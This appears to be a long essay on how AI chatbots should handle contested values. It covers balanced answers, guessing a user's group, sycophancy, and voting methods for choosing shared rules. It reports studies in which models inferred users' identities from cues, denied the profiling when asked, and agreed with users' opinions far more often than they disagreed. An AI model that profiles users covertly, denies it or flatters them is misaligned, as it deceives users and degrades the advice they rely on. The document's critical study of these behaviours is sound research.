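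Smaller studies suggest that balance doesn't reduce trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), about 80 people talked with a chatbot that was balanced, agreed with them or opposed them. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but people clearly trusted the opposing one less. Many users of the balanced chatbot felt that it had supported what they already thought, so a balanced answer doesn't necessarily make people reconsider.

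It is much less clear whether balanced answers shift opinion. The approval study asked people what they thought of an answer, not whether it had changed their minds. The chatbots in the voting experiment that Stray reports gave their own views, and those in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had a party identity and took a side. In the 2026 study, chatbots that defied expectations, for example by sharing the user's party but disagreeing with her, reduced polarisation, but they left people with less trust in AI than same-party chatbots that agreed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people who had been led to see a model as politically biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots slightly less. If perceived bias does reduce persuasion, a model with a reputation for balance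 could be more persuasive than an openly partisan one, and any remaining bias in its answers would matter more.

### False balance on facts

An answer that presents two sides is misleading when one side is mistaken. *Build for Everyone* (2026), by the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, describes an example. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 models would "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". When GLAAD then asked Llama 4 about "unwanted same-sex attraction", the model listed conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation, among the approaches that some people explore. All the major medical and mental health organisations in the United States have condemned this practice. The timing doesn't prove that Meta's policy caused the answer, but the example shows that a question about someone's feelings can also raise factual questions. Here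 they are whether a treatment works and whether it does harm, and the evidence on them is not evenly divided.

The usual reply is that an AI should balance opposing views only on questions of values. Stray and his colleagues chose their issues this way, asking whether people favour carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. If the daughter asks a partly factual question, such as whether care homes make old people decline faster, the chatbot should first tell her what research has found and how certain the finding is, then explain why people who accept it might still decide differently.

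Maximum equal approval doesn't enforce this separation. If both sides shared a false belief, an answer that repeated it might get more approval than one that corrected it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* hypothesizes that having to satisfy opponents will encourage accuracy, since each side will object to the other's falsehoods. A developer would need a separate check on facts.

### Treating a minority's rights as debatable

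GLAAD objects to more than factual errors. Its report criticises training data that present equal rights as "controversial" and declares that "Neutrality is no longer an option". An answer that lists several views can benefit a member of a minority by including hers, but it can also injure her by presenting her civic standing as one option among several.

Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions and put them to older models. GPT-4o answered 65% of them directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several views on 69% and avoided another 17%. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and human checks of small samples reached only 75% agreement.

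A chatbot can avoid the injury, at least in clear cases, by reporting that people disagree without agreeing that the question is open. If a gay man asks whether he deserves the same legal protection as his neighbours, the answer is yes, though the chatbot can also explain why some of them think otherwise.

But people also disagree about which questions concern equal rights. The approval study includes transgender athletes and birthright citizenship among its 20 issues and calls for balance on both. Some advocates would say these are questions of equal standing, while some opponents would say that fairness to women, or a nation's right to choose its members, is equally basic. Neither side can settle this by calling its position a right. When people disagree about how to apply equality, rather than whether some people are equals, an answer with reasons still seems appropriate, as long as it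 does not demean anyone.

Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) notes that the same problems affect other groups that are out of political favour. In some countries these include religious traditionalists, whose values current models tend to match less well. They also have reason to want models to describe them accurately.

### Evasion, and pressure from the majority

Someone who needs help may find a balanced answer frustrating. If the hospital is discharging the mother on Friday and the daughter has three days to decide, a summary of different opinions would waste the daughter's time. Participants in the approval study complained about generic talking points and answers that ignored the user's concerns, and one praised Grok for stating its answer right away.

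The answer with reasons meets part of this objection, because it starts with a practical step and ends with a question about her situation. If she replies that the mother wants to stay with her family and that a brother has a spare room and works from home, the chatbot can recommend that the mother try living with him for a month, with a nurse's visits arranged before Friday. It can do this by applying the family's own priorities to the facts, without deciding which side of the national disagreement is right. If the facts leave two good options and she asks which one to choose, it can tell her which consideration would decide between them. Some users will still want a plain opinion, and not getting one is a real drawback for them.

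Mentioning the 70% majority to the daughter may press her to conform, especially if she belongs to the minority and is already anxious about seeming different. The figure gives her no reason to think that independence is better for her mother. But without it, two paragraphs of equal length can suggest that the country is evenly split. The numbers matter for a policy question because a voter may want to know whether a proposal could pass. For a family decision, the chatbot can say that "many people" hold each view, which is accurate at 70/30, and give the figures if she asks. At 97/3 that wording would mislead, so the chatbot should add that the second view is rare. A developer could easily test how strongly a stated percentage sways people by showing the same answer with and without the figures.

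### A test for when the answer fits

An AI should answer that it depends on who is asked when well-informed people would still disagree, when acting on any of the views it presents as open would respect everyone's basic rights, and when the person asking is free to choose among them. The care-home question meets all three conditions. A question about a safe dose of the mother's medicine does not, because well-informed people would agree on the answer. A plan to lock her in her room for convenience also fails, because it would violate her basic rights. If the daughter asks whether the state will pay for a care-home place, she can't choose which rule applies, so the chatbot should tell her the rule the benefits office uses, though it can add that people dispute whether that rule is fair.

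The test applies only if the user is still undecided. If the daughter has already decided on family care, and her mother agrees, she needs help with night-time care and nursing, and it would be patronising to describe other people's opinions to her. If she has mentioned only her ethnicity or religion, that doesn't tell the chatbot what she thinks, so the test still applies.

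## Should an AI answer each user as that user's group would?

While asking about care homes, the daughter in the imagined country mentions that she is cooking for a festival celebrated mostly by the minority. The chatbot could ignore the remark, or it could infer that she belongs to the minority and lean towards family care. To lean that way, it would have to guess her group and then guess her beliefs from her group, though doing so may look considerate.

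### Asking, telling and guessing

A user can ask a chatbot to answer from a particular perspective ("What would our priest say?"). She need not share that perspective, and may only want to prepare for an argument with her uncle. She can also state her own values ("I think children owe their parents care") and get advice that starts from them. Or the chatbot can guess her values from signs of her ethnicity, religion or region, such as a name, a dialect or a recipe, and adapt its answer to them, which researchers call implicit personalisation.

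Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe all adaptation to a user as a change in what the model's next word depends on:

P(next word | words so far) becomes P(next word | words so far, user).

A developer can adapt a model's answers to the user with a persona prompt, which goes before the conversation and leaves the model unchanged. A product can also store a profile of facts and preferences from earlier conversations and retrieve whatever seems relevant, as ChatGPT began to do in early 2024. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on one person's or one group's data.

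The technique matters less than where the information came from. A stored profile might contain something the daughter said, such as "believes children should care for their parents", or a guess about her, such as "probably from the minority". A model can also make such a guess within a single conversation, without a profile or an instruction to guess.

### Guesses from food, hobbies and slang

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran 14,000 simulated conversations with three small open models to find out what the models infer about users. The simulated users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and friends' jokes about them. Some of the items were stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the model's assumptions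 about the user from its internal activity.

All three models inferred users' group identities, particularly gender and race, from the stereotyped items. For some groups, they did so even when the user had stated a different identity at the start. In one conversation, a user said he was a man and talked about designing clothes, and the model inferred that he was a woman. Nudging the model's internal activity towards the stated identity largely corrected such errors.

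These inferences can change the answers people get. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa (an African American festival) or of playground games. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues associated with White people changed none. One possible reason is that the default recommendations already match what the models associate with White users, so only other users' recommendations change. Another is that the cues associated with White people were weaker.

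Telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes increased the stereotyping, so it is not a reliable remedy. Removing the pattern of internal activity that a cue produced often worked better. However, this requires access to the model's internals, and in some models it also disturbed the effects of other cues.

Models do not respond to every cue. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), speech models made little use of the age and gender audible in a voice, but adapted sharply once they were given the speaker's gender. Film recommendations are also very different from advice about a mother. Still, a user who gets a different answer because of a recipe has no obvious way to discover this. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns that users may be unaware of the profiling, and Neplenbroek and colleagues cite evidence that models' responses deny it when users ask.

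### Can a model answer as a group would?

A chatbot that has correctly identified the daughter's group must still predict the group's views. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested whether language models can do this in Singapore, which has a Chinese majority, Malay and Indian minorities, and several large religions. They used the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 questions from the World Values Survey. They grouped people by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, using one or two of these traits at a time, which gave 98 subgroups of at least 30 people, such as Malay Muslims. The models had to predict each subgroup's most common answer to each question.

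To find the most divisive topics, Tan and colleagues calculated a modal diversity score for each question:

score = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*) ÷ log₂(min(number of subgroups, number of possible answers)),

where *p*(*m*) is the share of subgroups whose modal answer is *m*. For four subgroups and a yes/no question, the score is 0 if all four have the same modal answer, 0.81 if one differs from the other three, and 1 if they split evenly. Religious values were the most divisive topic, with an average of 0.318, and social trust the least, with 0.084. On 49 of the 214 questions, all subgroups had the same modal answer.

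Two groups can differ in their most common answer even when their members answer in much the same way. Science and technology had the second-highest score on this measure, at 0.292. But when Tan and colleagues compared the subgroups' full sets of answers, those on science and technology differed by only about 5% of the scale on average, less than those on ethics or security. Answers on religious values differed most in this comparison too, by about 15%.

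The researchers then told models to answer as a typical Singaporean who was, for example, Chinese and Buddhist. GPT-4.1, the best of four OpenAI models, gave the subgroup's most common answer 57.4% of the time. Seven smaller open models averaged 45.0%. After fine-tuning on the most common answers of 50 subgroups, the small models averaged 62.4% on the other 48, a gain of 17.4 percentage points. The training data included young people and Buddhists but not young Buddhists, so the models had learned to combine traits. Little of this gain carried over to answers in the models' own words. A judge model preferred the values in these answers over those in GPT-4.1's answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than it had before fine-tuning.

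The models did better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, though some of these gaps were tiny. Before training, the small models were right 50.7% of the time for Protestants and 43.4% for Buddhists, but the gap between men (44.8%) and women (44.5%) was much smaller. They were right 44.1% of the time for Chinese people, 44.6% for South Asians and 41.1% for Malays.

On the 48 unseen subgroups, fine-tuning narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served subgroups from 24.0% to 17.9%, but widened the gap in average error from 28.0% to 33.6%. Accuracy counts only predictions that exactly match the modal answer, while average error measures how far predictions were from that answer, as a share of the scale. Tan and colleagues calculated each gap by dividing the difference between the two subgroups' figures by the larger figure.

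The small models' results for religious groups, which were part of the training data, show how both can happen.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best and worst group | 50.7% and 42.7% | 66.7% and 61.5% |
| Difference as a share of the best | 15.8% | 7.8% |
| Error, worst and best group | 0.291 and 0.242 | 0.181 and 0.149 |
| Difference | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Difference as a share of the worst | 16.8% | 17.7% |

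Every religious group's error fell, and so did the difference between the highest and lowest errors. The relative gap grew only because the errors shrank faster than that difference did. The two measures can also give different results because accuracy counts all wrong answers the same, however far off they are. A model could be exactly right equally often for two groups, yet its wrong answers could be off by one step for the first group and five for the second.

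For religion, the widening is less worrying than it sounds, because a user experiences the error itself rather than its ratio to another group's error. For ethnicity, the absolute difference grew as well, since the error fell from 0.279 to 0.157 for Chinese people but only from 0.307 to 0.191 for Malays. The gap in accuracy between the two groups also widened. Giving each subgroup equal weight in the training data was evidently not enough to produce equal gains.

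### Misportrayed and flattened groups

A modal answer is only one option on a scale, but a user wants reasons and advice. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared free-text answers from models and people. They recruited 3,200 participants and studied 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Members of each group answered for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-4, were prompted to answer as a member. The researchers collected 100 answers per identity and question from each source.

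Wang and colleagues expected the models to resemble the outsiders. People writing online rarely say who they are, so a text that names a group may well have been written by someone outside it. The results partly supported this expectation. For a question about what life in America is like for a member of the group, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures of similarity and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

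The models also gave less varied answers than real group members did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so it tends to underrepresent the less common views within a group. For example, the models often described non-binary people as struggling to have their pronouns respected, while actual participants described using several sets of pronouns, or disagreements about who counts as non-binary.

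Prompts that used names typical of Black Americans usually produced answers closer to those of Black participants than prompts that used the label "Black man" or "Black woman" did. More randomness in word choice made the answers more varied, but GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's.

The models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to persist as long as models learn mainly by predicting online text, but they don't claim the same for models trained on data that link people's identities to their own words. The Singapore study used roughly that kind of data, because its survey answers came from the groups themselves, and this should reduce misportrayal. But it trained on only the most common answer to each question, which could make flattening worse. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may silence minorities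 within each subgroup.

### From a group's values to one person's

Even a perfect description of a group, including its disagreements, would be little help in predicting the daughter's view. If the between-group share in the imagined country were as small as it usually is for ethnic groups, about 1%, independence would be the more common view in both the minority and the majority. A chatbot guessing each user's view would then be right 70% of the time, with or without information about the user's group.

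In the sharply divided version, where two thirds of the minority favour family care, knowing each user's group would raise the figure to 78%. This is a real improvement, but the errors affect people who disagree with their group's most common answer, including most of the minority's women in the earlier example.

A test on real survey answers points to the same conclusion. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict how individual respondents to the World Values Survey had answered questions the models had not seen. The table shows the accuracy of several methods, with answers grouped into broad positions such as agree or disagree.

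| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, knowing demographic traits only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 50 of the person's other answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 200 of the person's other answers | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among people who answered most similarly | 73.7% |

GPT-4o would have done better if it had ignored the person and given the world's most common answer. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4o had no access to other respondents' answers. Newer models may also reason better. But the last row shows how much a person's own answers can reveal when used well. Adding demographic traits to those answers hardly helped GPT-4o.

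Few users will answer 200 questions, but a shorter description may be enough. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used language models to turn raters' earlier judgements into written descriptions of their values. These descriptions kept at least 70% of the useful information in the judgements, more than the raters' demographic traits contained. The daughter could also read and correct such a description, which she could hardly do with a pattern of internal activity.

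### What adapting offers, and what it risks

The best reason to adapt is that a chatbot that treats everyone alike still has values, and they match some users better than others. Kirk and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI system that described mostly Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A user planning another kind of wedding would have had to correct it before getting help. Adapting can also show respect for a user's moral outlook and give her some control over a system that others designed. It lets a developer serve people with incompatible values without choosing between them, at least where each person's choice affects mainly herself.

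These advantages belong mostly to adaptation that the user asks for. If the system guesses instead, she has no control, and if the guess is wrong, she gets neither respect nor useful advice. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, the longer first version of their article, call such inference a "non-consensual categorisation" of people. They mention a system that built value profiles from remarks in conversation. It inferred that one speaker valued benevolence because they said "I miss my mum", and that a parent valued power and conformity because they insisted that their daughter sleep in her own bed.

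Privacy is a problem even when the profile is accurate. A record of the daughter's religion or family quarrels could leak, or a relative who shares her tablet could read it. Where the minority faces discrimination, the entry "probably from the minority" could harm her whether or not it is true.

Relying on what users state also has a drawback. Kirk and colleagues note that people whom the defaults serve badly may have to do more work to adapt the system. If the default favours independence, the 70% get suitable advice at once, while the 30% have to explain themselves every time. This is a serious objection to a default that leans one way, but not to a chatbot that asks every daughter what matters most to her and her mother, because all the daughters then do the same amount of explaining.

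### Flattery and receptiveness

A chatbot that adapts to a user's beliefs may end up just agreeing with her. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) found that early chatbots already tended to agree with users. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, they gave five chatbots 333 opinions on subjects such as abortion and climate change, and the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed.

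If the daughter says she believes in family care, that is a good reason to help her plan for it. But her values don't determine whether a given plan will work. If she works nights and her mother wanders after dark, she needs to hear about the danger as much as anyone else would.

A chatbot can say this without being cold. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish deference, where a user's opinion changes the model's judgement, from receptiveness, which means showing an understanding of a view while remaining willing to disagree with it. A receptive but independent chatbot might tell the daughter that wanting her mother close makes sense, and that the present plan would leave her mother alone at the most dangerous time of day.

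Common tests for flattery don't separate it from a receptive tone. Isley and colleagues took comments from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had a model rewrite the comments that answered yes in a more receptive tone. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on standard measures of flattery. A developer who trained a chatbot to score low on these measures might therefore make it ruder rather than more honest.

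People seem to value the courtesy. When 200 participants compared original and rewritten replies, they rated the rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference was 1.66 points among participants who thought the person asking was in the wrong, so they were not just pleased to see that person treated leniently. Model-written replies were already fairly receptive, and rewriting them raised ratings by only 0.13 points.

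Simply telling a model to be receptive can make it more deferential. Isley and colleagues measured deference by comparing a model's verdict on a story told from the user's side with its verdict on a neutral account of the same events. A score of 0.5 means the user's side has no overall effect on the verdict, and a higher score means the model judges the user more leniently. Telling the models to be more receptive raised the score from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models first wrote down their judgement and then adjusted the tone, they became much more receptive and their scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50.

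The same order would suit personalised advice. The chatbot could first work out whether the plan is safe, then explain its conclusion in terms of the daughter's values. However, Isley and colleagues tested quarrels between people, not long relationships with a chatbot that remembers what its user believes. The pull towards agreement may be stronger in those relationships.

### Separate sources of advice

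Suppose the daughter's sister favours independence, and both women use chatbots that know their views. Each may come to the family meeting with a well-argued case for what she already thought, without having heard the other's reasons, and the outcome would affect their mother. Kirk and colleagues fear that personalised systems could do the same across a society, entrenching opinions and leaving people with less in common. But they argue mainly by analogy with social media and do not show that chatbots have had this effect.

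Some members of the groups that such products are aimed at share the worry. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, Dennis Petri, a religious-freedom scholar who shares some conservative views, explains why he declined to help train a conservative chatbot. He thinks users of such a product would be "outsourcing" their confirmation bias, and that people need help finding out when they are wrong.

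His criticism is right about a machine built to agree with its users. It applies less well to one that represents a tradition faithfully, because a church often teaches its members that they are wrong. A single shared chatbot would not solve the problem either, because its advice would also lean one way and everyone would hear the same bias. A user who knowingly consults a religious chatbot is in much the same position as the reader of a religious newspaper, who knows its viewpoint and can pick up another paper. But someone whom an ordinary chatbot has sorted into a group without telling them does not know that there is another version to ask for.

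### Setting bounds

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on personalisation. The law rules out some things for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets further limits. Users can personalise the system within those limits, and no lower tier can override a higher one. This leaves companies wide discretion, since one might allow a chatbot with far-right or far-left values and another only centrist ones.

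Some limit beyond the law seems necessary, because a faithful imitation of a group includes its worst views. When asked how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, one of the Singapore study's small models refused to answer for any of the 98 subgroups before fine-tuning. Afterwards it answered every question. Such answers are useful in a survey simulator, which should report these views accurately. But a chatbot would be dangerous if it advised a frightened woman according to her group's most common answer, even if she had asked for that perspective.

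The three tiers cover what a user may change, but a chatbot also needs a limit on what it may assume. Kirk and colleagues mention a simple one from Sparrow, an early Google DeepMind chatbot, which had a rule against making assumptions about the user. The rule needs some flexibility, because a chatbot has to make some assumptions, such as that a person writing in Turkish can read Turkish. A user will notice a wrong guess about language at once and can easily correct it, but may not notice when a wrong guess about values has removed an option they would have chosen.

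When the daughter mentions the festival, the chatbot can therefore give her the same answer it would give anyone else in her situation. It can ask what her mother wants, and suggest checking whether a care home's staff speak her mother's language, what food it serves and whether residents can worship there. These questions are useful for many families, and the chatbot can ask them without guessing which group the daughter belongs to. If she replies that her mother must stay with the family, the chatbot can base its advice on that, which is much better than relying on a guess.

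## How can one rule be chosen when groups disagree?

A chatbot can ask the daughter what she wants because her choice mainly affects her own family. Other decisions must have the same outcome for everybody, such as whether the imagined country's forum for carers should filter out posts that accuse people with parents in care homes of abandoning them. A model's default behaviour raises the same difficulty, because the model has to do something before any user has said what they want.

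Suppose the forum's owner is considering three rules. Rule A removes every post of this kind, rule B leaves them all up, and rule C removes only those aimed at a particular member. The members split 70/30, as the country does, and rate each rule from 0 to 10.

| Group | A: remove all | B: leave all up | C: remove personal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (70%) | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Minority (30%) | 0 | 10 | 6 |

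### The same opinions, different winners

A majority vote chooses A. So does the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. A gets 1.4 points per member, C 1.0 and B 0.6. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that ordinary training ranks options in the same way as the Borda count, so it would favour A too. A also has the highest average rating, with 7.0 against 6.7 for C and 4.4 for B. If the majority were 65% of the members instead of 70%, C would have the highest average.

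A rule that protects the worst-off group chooses the option whose lowest rating from any group is highest. The lowest ratings are 0 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C, so this rule chooses C. Maximum equal approval would also choose C, because the two sides' ratings of it are only one point apart.

A lottery weighted by group size would choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. On average, the majority would get 7.6 and the minority 3.0. Rule C gives them 7 and 6, so under the lottery the minority would get half as much as under C, and the majority only slightly more. The lottery makes more sense when no compromise exists. Without C, the vote, the Borda count and the average would all still choose A, while the worst-off rule would switch to B, where the worst-off group gets 2 instead of the 0 it gets under A. Only the lottery would give each side a chance in proportion to its size.

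*Position*, the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, warns that randomness is unsuitable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. But the forum could draw lots once for each disputed rule, rather than for each post, and apply the result consistently. Over many disputes, the minority would win about three in ten, which would matter a lot to people who otherwise lose every time.

Wu and Bodhwani stress that these procedures reflect different moral priorities. They think that when the stakes are high, predictive accuracy alone cannot justify the choice of procedure, which may need public or institutional backing.

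### What Arrow's theorem rules out

One might hope that mathematics could identify the best procedure. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, began in its modern form with a negative result by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. He considered procedures that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society, and set four conditions:

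- The procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Society's ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all four.

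This does not rule out every fair procedure. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual lesson that the fourth condition has to be given up, which leaves many reasonable methods.

In the forum example, giving it up means that adding options can change the winner. Suppose someone proposes two more rules, D and E. Everyone likes them less than C, but the majority prefers both to B and the minority prefers both to A. With five options, a first place earns four points in the Borda count, and C now beats A by 3.0 to 2.8, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C. The new options did reveal that the minority ranks A below every compromise on offer, so the change is less irrational than it looks. The danger is that a member who wanted C could propose D and E just to change the result. Some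 voting methods resist this when the added options are near-copies of an existing one, a property that Conitzer and colleagues consider important for chatbots.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. The average and the worst-off rule use ratings, so it doesn't cover them, but they assume that a 6 from one person means the same as a 6 from another. They also reward exaggeration. If the minority claims that C is worth 8 to it, the average for C rises to 7.3 and C beats A. If the minority claims that C is worth only 1, the worst-off rule chooses B, the minority's favourite. A later theorem shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

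The median is harder to manipulate than the average. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator's honest rating of a response is 3, and two others rate it 6. By reporting 0 instead, the first evaluator can lower the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. In the forum, however, the medians are the majority's ratings of 10, 2 and 7, so the minority's ratings don't affect them, whether honest or not.

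Conitzer and colleagues argue for using social choice theory in AI because developers already combine conflicting judgements, usually without saying how. They expect an explicit method to be fairer, more widely accepted and more accurate on factual questions. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same responses, a stated voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, a model learns to predict individual people's ratings, and the developer combines the predictions for a simulated sample of everyone the system affects. They admit that the theory leaves the choice of voting rule open. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known methods produce three different winners.

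The reward model must also be able to implement the chosen rule. If it is too simple, it can violate even a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) studies how much extra freedom the scores of individual responses would need for the model's ranking to respect unanimous and majority preferences. If they need a lot, a developer should suspect the reward model before the voting rule.

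### Who counts as a group?

The result of the worst-off rule depends heavily on how the developer divides people into groups, though the rule seems the natural choice for anyone worried about minorities.

Suppose the minority's rating of 6 for rule C is an average that includes a small congregation, 1% of the forum's members. Its members believe they have a duty to admonish one another by name, so they rate C at 1 and B at 10. The other 29% rate C at about 6.2. If the developer counts the congregation separately, the lowest ratings become 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and B wins under the worst-off rule. Choosing B instead of C raises the congregation's rating from 1 to 10, but lowers the majority's from 7 to 2 and the average across all members from 6.7 to 4.4.

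The developer could also divide the members by region. If each region contained the same mix of opinions, every region would rate the rules at 7.0, 4.4 and 6.7, and A would win under the worst-off rule. Three ways of dividing the members therefore lead to three different rules, even though the members' opinions stay the same.

Setting a minimum size for groups would prevent a tiny group from deciding everything, but it could exclude an indigenous people with a strong claim to protection. The developer needs a reason for recognising a group, such as a history of exclusion or an unusually large stake in the decision. An unusual rating is not enough, because if groups are small enough, at least one will always have an unusual rating.

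### Training a model for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the worst-off rule into a training method. They first proved that a model trained on a single reward model serves a group worse the more its preferences differ from other groups' and the smaller its share of the data. Their method instead learns a separate reward model for each group, without being told who belongs to which:

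1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with that many reward models.
2. The program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, then repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
4. During the chatbot's training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

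In symbols, the method looks for the chatbot that maximises

min over groups *u* of (expected reward for *u*) − *β* × (drift from the original model).

In a small test, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because a review can be both positive and short.

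A larger test used a model with seven billion parameters and three datasets, each with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's. The figures are simple averages of the results Chakraborty and colleagues report for the three datasets.

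| Training method | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups at 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The minority gained nearly 12 points over the first method, and the majority lost nothing. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its reward models from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the second row is a fairer comparison, and there the gain is about 4 points. Each original result is based on 50 questions, too few to measure a difference of that size reliably. Much of the benefit may therefore come from balancing the data, which is far simpler.

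The method's strength is that it groups people by their choices, since ethnicity and gender predict people's judgements so poorly. But the developer still sets the number of groups. With two groups in the forum, the program would probably put the congregation in with the rest of the minority and choose C, but with three, it would choose B if it found the congregation.

Preference data reveal only the gaps between a group's scores, so they can't show which group is worst off. If we added 10 to all the minority's ratings, making them 10, 20 and 16, they would predict the same choices. But the lowest ratings would be 10 for A, 2 for B and 7 for C, so the worst-off rule would choose A. Before applying the rule, the developer has to decide which scores count as equally bad for each group.

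*MPO* (2025), a follow-up, relates the worst-off rule to a weighted average of the groups' rewards. In the forum, C has the highest weighted average when the majority's weight is between 44% and 67%. Protecting the minority therefore amounts to giving the majority somewhat less weight than its actual 70% share. This may be easier to explain to the members than a rule about the worst-off group.

### Stating who sits on the jury

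*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that requires the developer to state openly whose judgement counts. A program learns to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then chooses the composition of an imaginary jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The program draws raters who fit that composition, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and takes the median of their averages.

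Suppose twelve jurors rated the forum's three rules and the highest average won. With nine or more jurors from the majority, the jury would choose A. With eight, A and C would tie. With six or seven, it would choose C, and with five or fewer, B. The jury's composition determines the outcome, but at least anyone can see who is on the jury and object.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries to judge toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the raters in a large existing dataset. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The other 86% of verdicts stayed the same despite the large change in membership, which fits the evidence that groups overlap heavily in their judgements.

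The program also predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a standard model that gives one answer for everybody, with an average error of 0.62 rating points instead of 1.05. Because it models individuals instead of treating a group as having one opinion, it can predict different ratings for two Black women on the same jury. The developer still uses group labels to fill the jury seats.

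The jurors themselves take no part, so a person whose past ratings help to remove a post never sees it or hears another juror's argument. The method can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. This shows how fragile a decision is, but it would also help a developer get a verdict they already wanted. The forum's owner should therefore fix and publish the jury's composition before using the method on any posts.

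### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public what the rules should be. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had already read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.

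Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, and participants added more than a thousand. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive entries, 275 remained.

The software then sorted people by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. To select statements that both groups liked, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus:

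consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

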